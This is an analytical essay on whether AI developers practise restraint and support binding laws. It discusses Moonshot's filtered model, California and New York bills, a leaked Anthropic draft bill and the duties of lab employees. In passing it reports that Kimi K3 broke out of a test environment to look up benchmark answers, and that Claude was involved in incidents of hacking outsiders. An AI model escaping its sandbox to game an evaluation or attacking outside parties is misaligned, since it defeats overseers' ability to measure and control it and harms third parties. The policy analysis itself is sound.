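In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that provides unusually direct evidence of how restraint affects a single model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%.

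The released model therefore failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, 19% compared with 9.5%. But it still solved 81%, far more than the 33.3% its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved. Without Moonshot's cuts, the model's hacking score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that rise by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

The effect on the public was probably smaller still, because attackers can choose among models. V4.1-Flash, an open model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, compared with 90.5% for Moonshot's unfiltered version. By this measure, Moonshot's decision to withhold that version lowered the best score available to an attacker from these two developers by 4.8 points, about half the reduction in Moonshot's own model. The benefit lasts only until somebody releases a stronger open model or retrains Moonshot's on the missing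 material.

Still, Moonshot gave up some capability without a guarantee that DeepSeek would do the same, with no obvious loss of ordinary usefulness. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a leading test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's choice also casts some doubt on the assumption that Chinese developers will take up whatever dangerous work American companies refuse to do.

Moonshot may have acted out of concern for the public, to reduce political pressure, or both. The White House had accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and K3 drew scrutiny in August for breaking out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. The motive affects what we should expect from other companies, though it makes no difference to the scores. If Moonshot acted because of the pressure, a rival that isn't under scrutiny has less reason to do the same.

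Comparing the two versions isolates the effect on Moonshot's own model, but we can't observe what other developers would have done if Moonshot had kept the material. To find out whether its restraint spreads, we would have to see what DeepSeek and other open-weight developers do with their next models. If several of them removed similar material and said they were following Moonshot, that would be good evidence of influence. If they did so only after a government demanded it, the government would deserve most of the credit.

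## What counts as supporting a binding rule

Because rivals may not copy a careful company, much depends on whether developers help to pass laws that bind all of them. Nearly every frontier developer has asked for regulation at some point, so a general statement of support tells us very little. Four tests give a better idea of what a company is doing:

1. *Specific.* The company names a bill it supports, or describes a rule precisely enough that a legislator could tell whether a bill contains it.
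2. *Costly.* The company gives something up to support the rule, such as money, allies or the goodwill of a government that dislikes regulation.
3. *Consistent.* The company asks officials for the same thing in private as it does in public.
4. *Self-binding.* The rule would make the company do something it would not otherwise do, or stop it from doing something it would.

A company can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a company that openly fights every bill is consistent but supports none of them. If a company backs a law that requires only what it already does, it may make powerful enemies but accepts no new limit. Anthropic's support for export controls on chips is specific, but the controls mainly bind chipmakers and Chinese developers, so this support is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept limits on itself.

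Consistency is the hardest to check, because outsiders seldom see private lobbying. In May 2023, Sam Altman told US senators that he favoured an agency to license the most capable models. A month later, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged European officials not to class its general-purpose systems as high-risk. A company can want one rule and oppose another, but the senators were unlikely to infer OpenAI's position in Europe from Altman's testimony.

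A company may also oppose a state bill because it sincerely prefers a national law. We can then ask whether it supports a national bill that is at least as strict.

### California's first attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

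OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate instead. Elon Musk wrote that California should probably pass it. He was supporting a specific bill that would have covered his own company, xAI, but he gave up little by posting about it on his own social network.

Anthropic asked for changes first. Wiener then revised the bill, partly on the company's advice, and removed a planned government oversight body (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). In August, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

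Amodei gave his own account in a long post in early December 2026, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技) translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He recalls spending hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He concluded that all the large AI companies hated the bill and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. So he wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, and drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. He then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He says that an investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright, and that he called Newsom to repeat the company's cautious support.

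If this account is accurate, Anthropic did far more than its lukewarm letter suggested. Its support was specific and took a lot of its chief executive's time. But Anthropic also helped weaken the bill, and the weaker version won over none of the companies it was meant to reassure. Amodei thinks the original bill never had a chance. He may be right, but the weaker bill was vetoed, so there is no evidence here that his compromise improved its chances.

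His account does show that what is politically possible depends partly on the companies. If Newsom would have signed the bill once a large developer became neutral, then OpenAI, Google or Meta could have got it signed by dropping its opposition, and none of them can excuse that opposition by saying the bill was bound to fail.

### The transparency laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators made concessions before the bill passed, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and keeping assessments of models for internal use out of public disclosures.

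In the two-firm example, a fine changes a firm's choice only if it is larger than the gain from going Fast. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A $1 million penalty might persuade a company to file a report on time, but it would not stop one from releasing a model worth billions.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and wrote that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. By the fourth test this is weak support, since the law required little new of Anthropic. The endorsement still has some value, because a company can quietly abandon a voluntary practice, as Anthropic abandoned its original promise to pause, but not a legal requirement. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that met federal or European requirements as compliant with the state's.

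Amodei says in the December post that Anthropic drafted a stronger version of SB 53, and that the sponsors had to make concessions until another large company was at least neutral. He also says Anthropic described the law at the time as only a beginning.

New York's RAISE Act, which also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, followed a similar course. The legislature passed it with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the act while calling for a national law.

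CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law. A company therefore has reason to back a modest bill whether it wants a law or wants to avoid new limits.

### Preemption and political spending

*Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It can strengthen regulation if the federal law is stricter than the state laws it displaces, but it only removes rules if the federal law sets no standard of its own.

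In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for a national approach that would override state AI laws. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. Amodei criticized the ban in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument". Quartz reported that he warned it would leave the states unable to act and the country without a national policy, and that he proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei's opposition does well on every test that outsiders can check, because he opposed a specific clause in the president's main bill to keep states free to regulate his own company.

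Supporters of preemption tried again late in 2025 but failed to add it to a defence bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet companies lobbying for preemption, including Google and Nvidia.

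A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it was the best federal proposal so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The two representatives introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

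OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as their draft. The blueprint appeared one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI can point to it when critics say that the company mentions federal law only to defeat state bills. How much the blueprint counts as support for binding rules depends on which bills OpenAI then works to pass.

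Political spending gives some idea of how hard each side tried. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates), began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports one national framework instead of many state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. By early 2026, Meta had reportedly committed $65 million to its own committees for state elections.

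On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and the New York Post later put the company's spending at $40 million. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC with similar aims (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Based on these incomplete figures, opponents of strict state laws had about four times as much money.

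The spending means that Anthropic's support costs it money, though it has the drawbacks of any corporate money in elections. It also raises the question of whether Brockman's political donation fits the call for shared limits on superintelligence that he and Altman made in November 2026. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, to Leading the Future, and someone can want federal limits while opposing state laws. But if he wants the shared limits to be binding, we would expect him to press the committee to support candidates who would vote for them.

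### Voluntary codes and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

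No such law backs the White House accord of September 2026, which is only morally binding. All six invited companies signed it, including Meta.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | White House accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Cautious support after amendments | Signed | Signed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| **Google** | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Refused | Signed |
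| **xAI** | Musk in favour | Signed one chapter | Signed |

The companies agreed most readily to the accord, the document with the fewest legal consequences, so signing it is poor evidence that a company would support a law.

A voluntary commitment can still prepare the way for a binding rule. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and eleven other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers in California. By then it was hard to argue that nobody knew how to write one. The accord might likewise prepare the way for rules on outside evaluators. As more evaluators work inside companies, legislators will learn what access they need, how long their work takes and what it costs.

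But the law that followed the Seoul promises went little further than the promises themselves. If legislators mostly enact what companies already do, a weak voluntary commitment may limit how far the later law goes. The accord could also replace a law if Congress concludes that the companies have dealt with the problem.

The signatories' next actions will help determine whether the accord becomes a substitute for law or preparation for it. A company that intends to keep its promises loses little from a law that holds its rivals to the same ones. It might reasonably worry about penalties for honest mistakes or tests that become outdated, but it could ask for a bill that deals with those problems. A company that cites the accord as a reason to reject any bill is using it as a substitute. Amodei treated it as preparation in November, when he noted that the accord had called for steps like Anthropic's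 embedded evaluators and then proposed to require them by law.

A Massachusetts bill would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three companies disagreed about it, and Amodei names Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic pressed for bills stronger than SB 53. Google and OpenAI may object to the four-month schedule or to state regulation in general. But both promised in the accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so they have a duty to tell legislators what kind of audit law they would accept.

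### What Anthropic asked for in 2026

Anthropic's proposals became more demanding during the year. In his June essay, Amodei moved from supporting transparency laws to calling for mandatory tests and for government power to block dangerous models. He thought the evidence of danger had become undeniable, particularly after the company's Mythos Preview model showed how much frontier AI could do in cyberattacks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

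Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay. According to Axios, these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. On preemption, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

Amodei published a three-step plan in September. The first step was embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone. The second was coordination between companies in democratic countries. In the third, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The November essay turned part of the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

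By the fourth test, the November outline is the strongest of these proposals, because its speed limits would restrict what Anthropic most wants to do with its best models. The outline is less specific than a bill, but a legislator could check whether a bill contains each of its five elements. Amodei also set a limit to his support in December, when he wrote that he would back a verifiable global pause that included China, but that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻.

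### The leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the 37-page text never names the company. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold, and would require outside evaluators to assess the most powerful ones every 180 days. A federal court in Washington could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days.

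The conditions for suspending a model were narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade the court, and no other agency could suspend a model. States would lose the power to make their own rules on safety disclosures, incident reports and outside evaluation.

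Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would displace the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also require the court to weigh the harm that a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. It would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

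Hashim also credits the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on companies' security and ways to deal with escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's June framework would look like as a bill, and that the risk thresholds came from California law. He argued that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress will not pass a safety law unless it limits the states. He promised to rewrite the preemption clauses so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

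Mowshowitz replied that a government facing an irreversible danger should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei's June essay took as its model, can ground an aircraft immediately by emergency order. In December, Amodei argued that an agency with unlimited discretion may be more lenient than one that has to justify its decisions to a court. Aviation gives this argument some support, since the agency was among the last major regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes. But this only shows that an agency may be slow to use its power. It could still act on the day it needed to, while a court that had to decide first could take longer. A law could avoid both problems by letting the agency act at once and requiring it to defend the order in court within days.

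The draft was specific, and its obligations would also have bound Anthropic, though the same text would have shielded the company from state action. It did worst on consistency with Anthropic's earlier position. When the company endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed. According to Hashim, the 2026 draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

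Amodei admitted in his December post that the preemption clauses were too broad and that Anthropic should not have packaged the text as a complete bill. He took responsibility but said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington. His account makes deliberate deception less likely. But the congressional offices that asked for legislative language might well have used the text, and a broad preemption clause would displace state laws whether or not its breadth was deliberate. The text is also hard to reconcile with his claim, in the same post, that there is no difference between what Anthropic publishes and what it advocates elsewhere.

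### Calvin's nine criticisms

The draft angered Calvin and led him to ask what kind of company Anthropic was. His list of nine criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers more than lobbying. Four concern the company's growth: its team to design its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its report that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Two are the changes to its safety policy, which weakened its promise to pause. The last three are a letter to Congress, the remark about safety from second place, and the leaked draft.

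Amodei answered that the first four of Calvin's examples were ordinary business decisions that predated his call for pacing. He defended the two policy changes and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three examples better. He also listed steps that he said were good for safety and costly to the company, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, delaying the release of Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these steps far outweighed Calvin's examples.

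Most items on both lists are about restraint. Delaying a model is valuable, but it doesn't make a company's advice to Congress more accurate. The letter matters most here, because in it Anthropic told Congress that a configuration error was the best explanation for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and that the incidents should not be read as a sign that the model had the wrong goals. Anthropic later withdrew that description. Legislators deciding whether to regulate loss of control need to know whether such incidents are evidence of it. A developer with a duty to support rules must at least not give legislators a more comforting explanation than its evidence allows.

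Amodei's best example is his work on state laws. In the December post, he says the passage of SB 53 allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. He believes this is one reason parts of the federal government have been hostile to Anthropic. The company's dispute with the Pentagon is another, so we can't tell how much of the hostility the lobbying caused. But few companies would choose to add to such a dispute by promoting laws the White House opposed.

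### Whether a weaker bill is enough

Amodei wrote the December post in reply to Bullock, who had said that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that people should now judge the company by its actions. The two men agree that AI needs binding rules, but disagree about whether supporting a weaker bill that can pass fulfils a developer's duty or is a way to avoid a stronger one.

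Which law to support depends on how much each would lower the risk of disaster and how likely each is to pass. In the two-firm example, suppose a strong law would lower the risk from 10% to 2%, and a weak one would lower it only to 7%. If the strong law has a 15% chance of passing and the weak one has a 60% chance, a campaign for the strong law lowers the expected risk by 1.2 percentage points and a campaign for the weak one lowers it by 1.8, so the weak law is the better choice.

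Now suppose the weak law would also cancel state laws that already lower the risk by two points. Passing it would then lower the risk only from 10% to 9%, and the campaign would reduce the expected risk by 0.6 points. If the strong law would still lower the risk to 2% after displacing the state laws, it becomes the better choice, even though it is much less likely to pass.

Amodei has good evidence that weak bills can be worth supporting. SB 53 passed after the stronger SB 1047 failed, and CSIS found the same pattern across the states. He also thinks safety advocates helped create the coalition against regulation by promoting too strong a bill in 2024 and making it a partisan cause on social media. His critics also accept some compromises. Encode sponsored SB 53, whose maximum penalty fell by 90%, and LawAI was willing to call an improved version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft an excellent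 first step.

The critics have a better case against the leaked draft, because a stronger bipartisan bill was already before Congress. Hashim argues that the politics had also changed since July, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and warnings from employees. A company that circulates a weaker text in these conditions may leave everyone else negotiating from a lower starting point. Amodei answers that the draft covered only the June framework, and that Anthropic expected many legislators to combine it with other parts, including his newer ideas about pacing. That is a fair account of his intent, but a legislator who wanted a law the industry would tolerate could still have read the draft as the terms on which Anthropic would support one.

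The aftermath of SB 53 also counts against the draft. Amodei himself says California's weak law was useful because other states could then pass stronger ones. The draft would have prevented this on several of the most important subjects. Mowshowitz judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. It might therefore not have met even the minimum condition for a rule worth supporting.

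A developer can therefore fulfil its duty by supporting a weak bill if the bill improves on existing law and leaves room for a stronger one. The developer should also have sought the stronger one first, or at least not have helped make it impossible. Anthropic's support for SB 53 meets these conditions if its account of the negotiations is right, but the leaked draft does not. OpenAI, Google and Meta would find it harder to defend a weak bill as the best available, because their opposition in 2024 was one reason a stronger bill was unavailable.

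Since the leak, Amodei has said that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that Anthropic will support bills or seek to amend them depending on how well they match his five principles. The FRONTIER Act is an early chance to do this. Anthropic could ask for narrower preemption, support keeping the licensing of evaluators, and propose its own provisions on security and escaped models as amendments. If it opposed the act because the government could block a model without going to court first, it would need to show that a court could act quickly enough.

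## What employees of AI firms owe

A company can delay a model or back a bill only through the people who work there. If Anthropic ought to delay a model, somebody has to decide not to start a training run, and if Google ought to support an audit law, somebody has to tell its lobbyists to back it. Most employees never make such decisions. They write code, test models or sell subscriptions, and the company would do much the same without any one of them. So it isn't obvious how much of the company's duty falls on each employee.

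### How a firm's duties reach its staff

On one view, very little of an AI firm's duty falls on its employees, because their role limits them to their jobs. A company couldn't function if every engineer reopened every board decision. Someone hired to make training more efficient should do that well and leave policy to the policy staff.

This is a good reason for an engineer not to speak in her company's name without permission, but it can't excuse everything she does at work. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Applbaum discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then the revolutionaries who had the king beheaded. Sanson could say he was only doing his job, which required someone who didn't choose whom to execute. Applbaum argues that a role cannot by itself make an otherwise wrong act permissible.

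A second view is that employees are *complicit*, meaning that they share responsibility for a harm because they took part in it. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), gives the example of the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Each crew made almost no difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds every crew member accountable for it because each intended to do his part in the raid. Hormio (2017), in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, applies this idea of a "participatory intention" to employees of corporations that contribute to climate change. She adds that complicity does not always deserve blame, and that sometimes regret is enough. At an AI firm, a researcher who joins a pretraining team intends to help build a more powerful model, while a cook in the canteen intends only to make lunch.

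Complicity gives the researcher a reason to stop contributing, even if stopping changes nothing, but less guidance on what to do while she stays. Stephanie Collins argues in *Group Duties* (2019) that when an organisation has a duty, its members must use their roles, as far as they can, to get the organisation to fulfil it. Hormio similarly thinks that organisations will not meet their obligations unless enough members push for it or a law forces them to. She considers pushing for it the most important responsibility individuals have, and thinks this responsibility is greatest for people in key positions.

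On Collins's account, employees inherit both of the firm's duties, but in a different form. If a company ought to support a bill, an employee must do what her position allows to make the company support it, but she does not have to get the bill passed. If the company already supports the bill, she may have little to do beyond her ordinary work. The head of a research division owes much more than a recruiter, because executives will listen to him and the next model depends on his team.

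What an employee knows also matters. Hormio points out that institutions influence what their members know, and that this can excuse those members. If a company shares its incident reports with only a small group, its other employees have a partial excuse, but those who read the reports don't.

### What an employee can do

An employee who thinks her company is failing in either duty has five main options.

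| Option | Cost to the employee | Likely effect | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue inside the firm | Time and goodwill | Can change a decision before the firm makes it, but the public never hears the argument | Either, depending on what she asks for |
| Sign a public statement | Low if the employer agrees, higher if it objects | Tells legislators and colleagues how many insiders share a concern | Support for rules |
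| Testify or inform legislators | Possible legal trouble or dismissal | Supplies evidence that few outsiders have | Support for rules |
| Refuse certain work | Promotion, perhaps the job | Slows a project until someone else takes over | Restraint |
| Resign | Salary, unvested shares and access | Ends her contribution and may attract attention | Restraint, and support for rules if she then campaigns |

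Refusing certain work does not always mean resigning, because a researcher can ask to move from making models more capable to making them safer. If she transfers, she keeps her influence and stops doing the work she objects to, although her employer can still hire someone else to do it.

An employee who resigns gives up a personal advantage, as a firm does when it delays a model, and may also lose her influence over the company. If she stays, she keeps that influence but also continues to contribute to the company's work. A firm faces a similar choice between holding back and staying in the AI race so that it will be heard in Washington, and the employee's decision to stay needs a similar justification. If she says she is staying to keep her influence, she should be able to name a decision she has tried to change. She should also remember that her shares may be worth a great deal of money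 if she stays, which makes it easier to believe that staying is right.

### Replacing one researcher

An employee can use a version of the replaceability defence by arguing that if she left, someone else would do her job. Her case differs from a firm's because her successor would work for the same company, under the same safety policy. A careful company that slows down may lose its lead to a careless one, but the departure of one researcher hardly changes that lead.

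But few people can do frontier research, so a company may struggle to replace her. Suppose her work makes the company's progress 1% faster than if her job were empty. The company takes six months to find a successor, who does the job 80% as well. Her departure sets the company back about two days in the first year and less than a day each year after that. If a hundred researchers left together, the delay would be more than a hundred times as long, because the company would run out of good candidates.

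Whether a researcher's resignation makes the public safer depends on her work. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the race slows very slightly. If a safety researcher leaves and her successor catches only 80% of the flaws she would have caught, the public is less safe. The case for resigning is therefore stronger for people who make models more capable. A safety researcher might still leave if she thought the company was using her work mainly to improve its reputation. A researcher who moves to a less careful rival may add more danger than she removed by leaving.

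The bargaining power of these employees may not last. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. As this continues, a company will lose less when any one person leaves, so employees who want to use the threat of leaving have a reason to do so soon.

### The staff letters of 2024 and 2026

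On 9 September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published a letter asking Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned that the most powerful AI models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. They also thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers and guard against them.

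The letter didn't prevent Newsom's veto, but it is a good example of support for a binding rule. It backed a specific bill that would have bound the signatories' own employers. Current staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed it even though their companies opposed the bill, which usefully showed legislators that people with inside knowledge did not all share their company's view.

About ten times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said that society might need to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to back international work on tools,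 both technical and political, that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" once AI development is automated.

The statement's page at one point listed 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and the start-up Thinking Machines. *Pacing the Frontier*, an unofficial copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to figures reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able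 to Pace the Frontier*.

Employees risked much less by signing than they had in 2024, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most signatories. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories' comments show less agreement than a reader might infer from their number. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that nobody would leave unilaterally, and wrote that survival required a coordinated slowdown. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Another OpenAI employee signed with mixed feelings because he opposed regulatory capture. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his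 company was contributing to the race.

Such different people could sign because the request was vague. "Tools" might mean an inspectorate that could impose fines, or only better ways to measure progress. The statement therefore does poorly on specificity, a test the 2024 letter passed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the statement also played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was merely dangerous or almost certain to collapse, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement.

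A vague statement can still be useful in a race that depends on trust. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because he thought it would help create *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. If firms race mainly because they doubt each other, a public request from a rival's chief scientist for a way to slow down might reduce that doubt. Legislators could also add what the statement left out. In the press release *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, supported the petition and called for mandatory rules.

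### Whether the signatories could simply stop

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics most often complained that the signatories were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was one of these critics. Others, including someone at Google DeepMind, accused the signatories of virtue signalling.

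The complaint misdescribes the request. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down later. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Slowing down later requires ways to check on rivals and on other countries, which an engineer can't create by leaving her job. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy defended signing the petition because it asked the government for something the companies could not do alone.

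The complaint is much fairer when made against the executives who signed. Four months later, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next pretraining run without any new tools from the government. Competitive pressure makes such a delay expensive, but it did not rule one out in July. The AI Daily Brief also argues that people this senior could have proposed a date, a first draft of the criteria or a coalition. Amodei proposed much more in his essays that autumn, which suggests he could have asked for more in July.

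Ordinary employees could also have done more together than any of them could alone. More than 500 people at Anthropic signed the statement, but it did not include a promise to stop a particular kind of work if enough colleagues there and at other companies promised the same. Employees could have made such a promise without their employers' consent. American antitrust law is generally more lenient towards employees who act together than towards companies that do, although it is unclear whether it would protect a strike over the pace of research.

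The signatories could also have asked for more than the development of tools. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation, for example by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The project accepts that preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. But if the project is right, the signatories could have asked Congress for a domestic law as well as international tools.

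So an employee who signed did a little to fulfil the duty to support rules, and a junior engineer may not have had a much better opportunity to do so. The signature did nothing to satisfy a duty of restraint. Signing once, with her employer's approval, is a very small sacrifice for someone who believes that her daily work raises the risk of mass death.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One signatory went much further and left the industry. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in early September 2026, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would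 act responsibly.

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought agreements between American companies had become more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

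He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still had shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up his whole stake in the industry. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. His reason for leaving was closer to Kutz's idea of complicity than to ordinary whistleblowing, since he objected to taking part in the race and did not report a particular breach.

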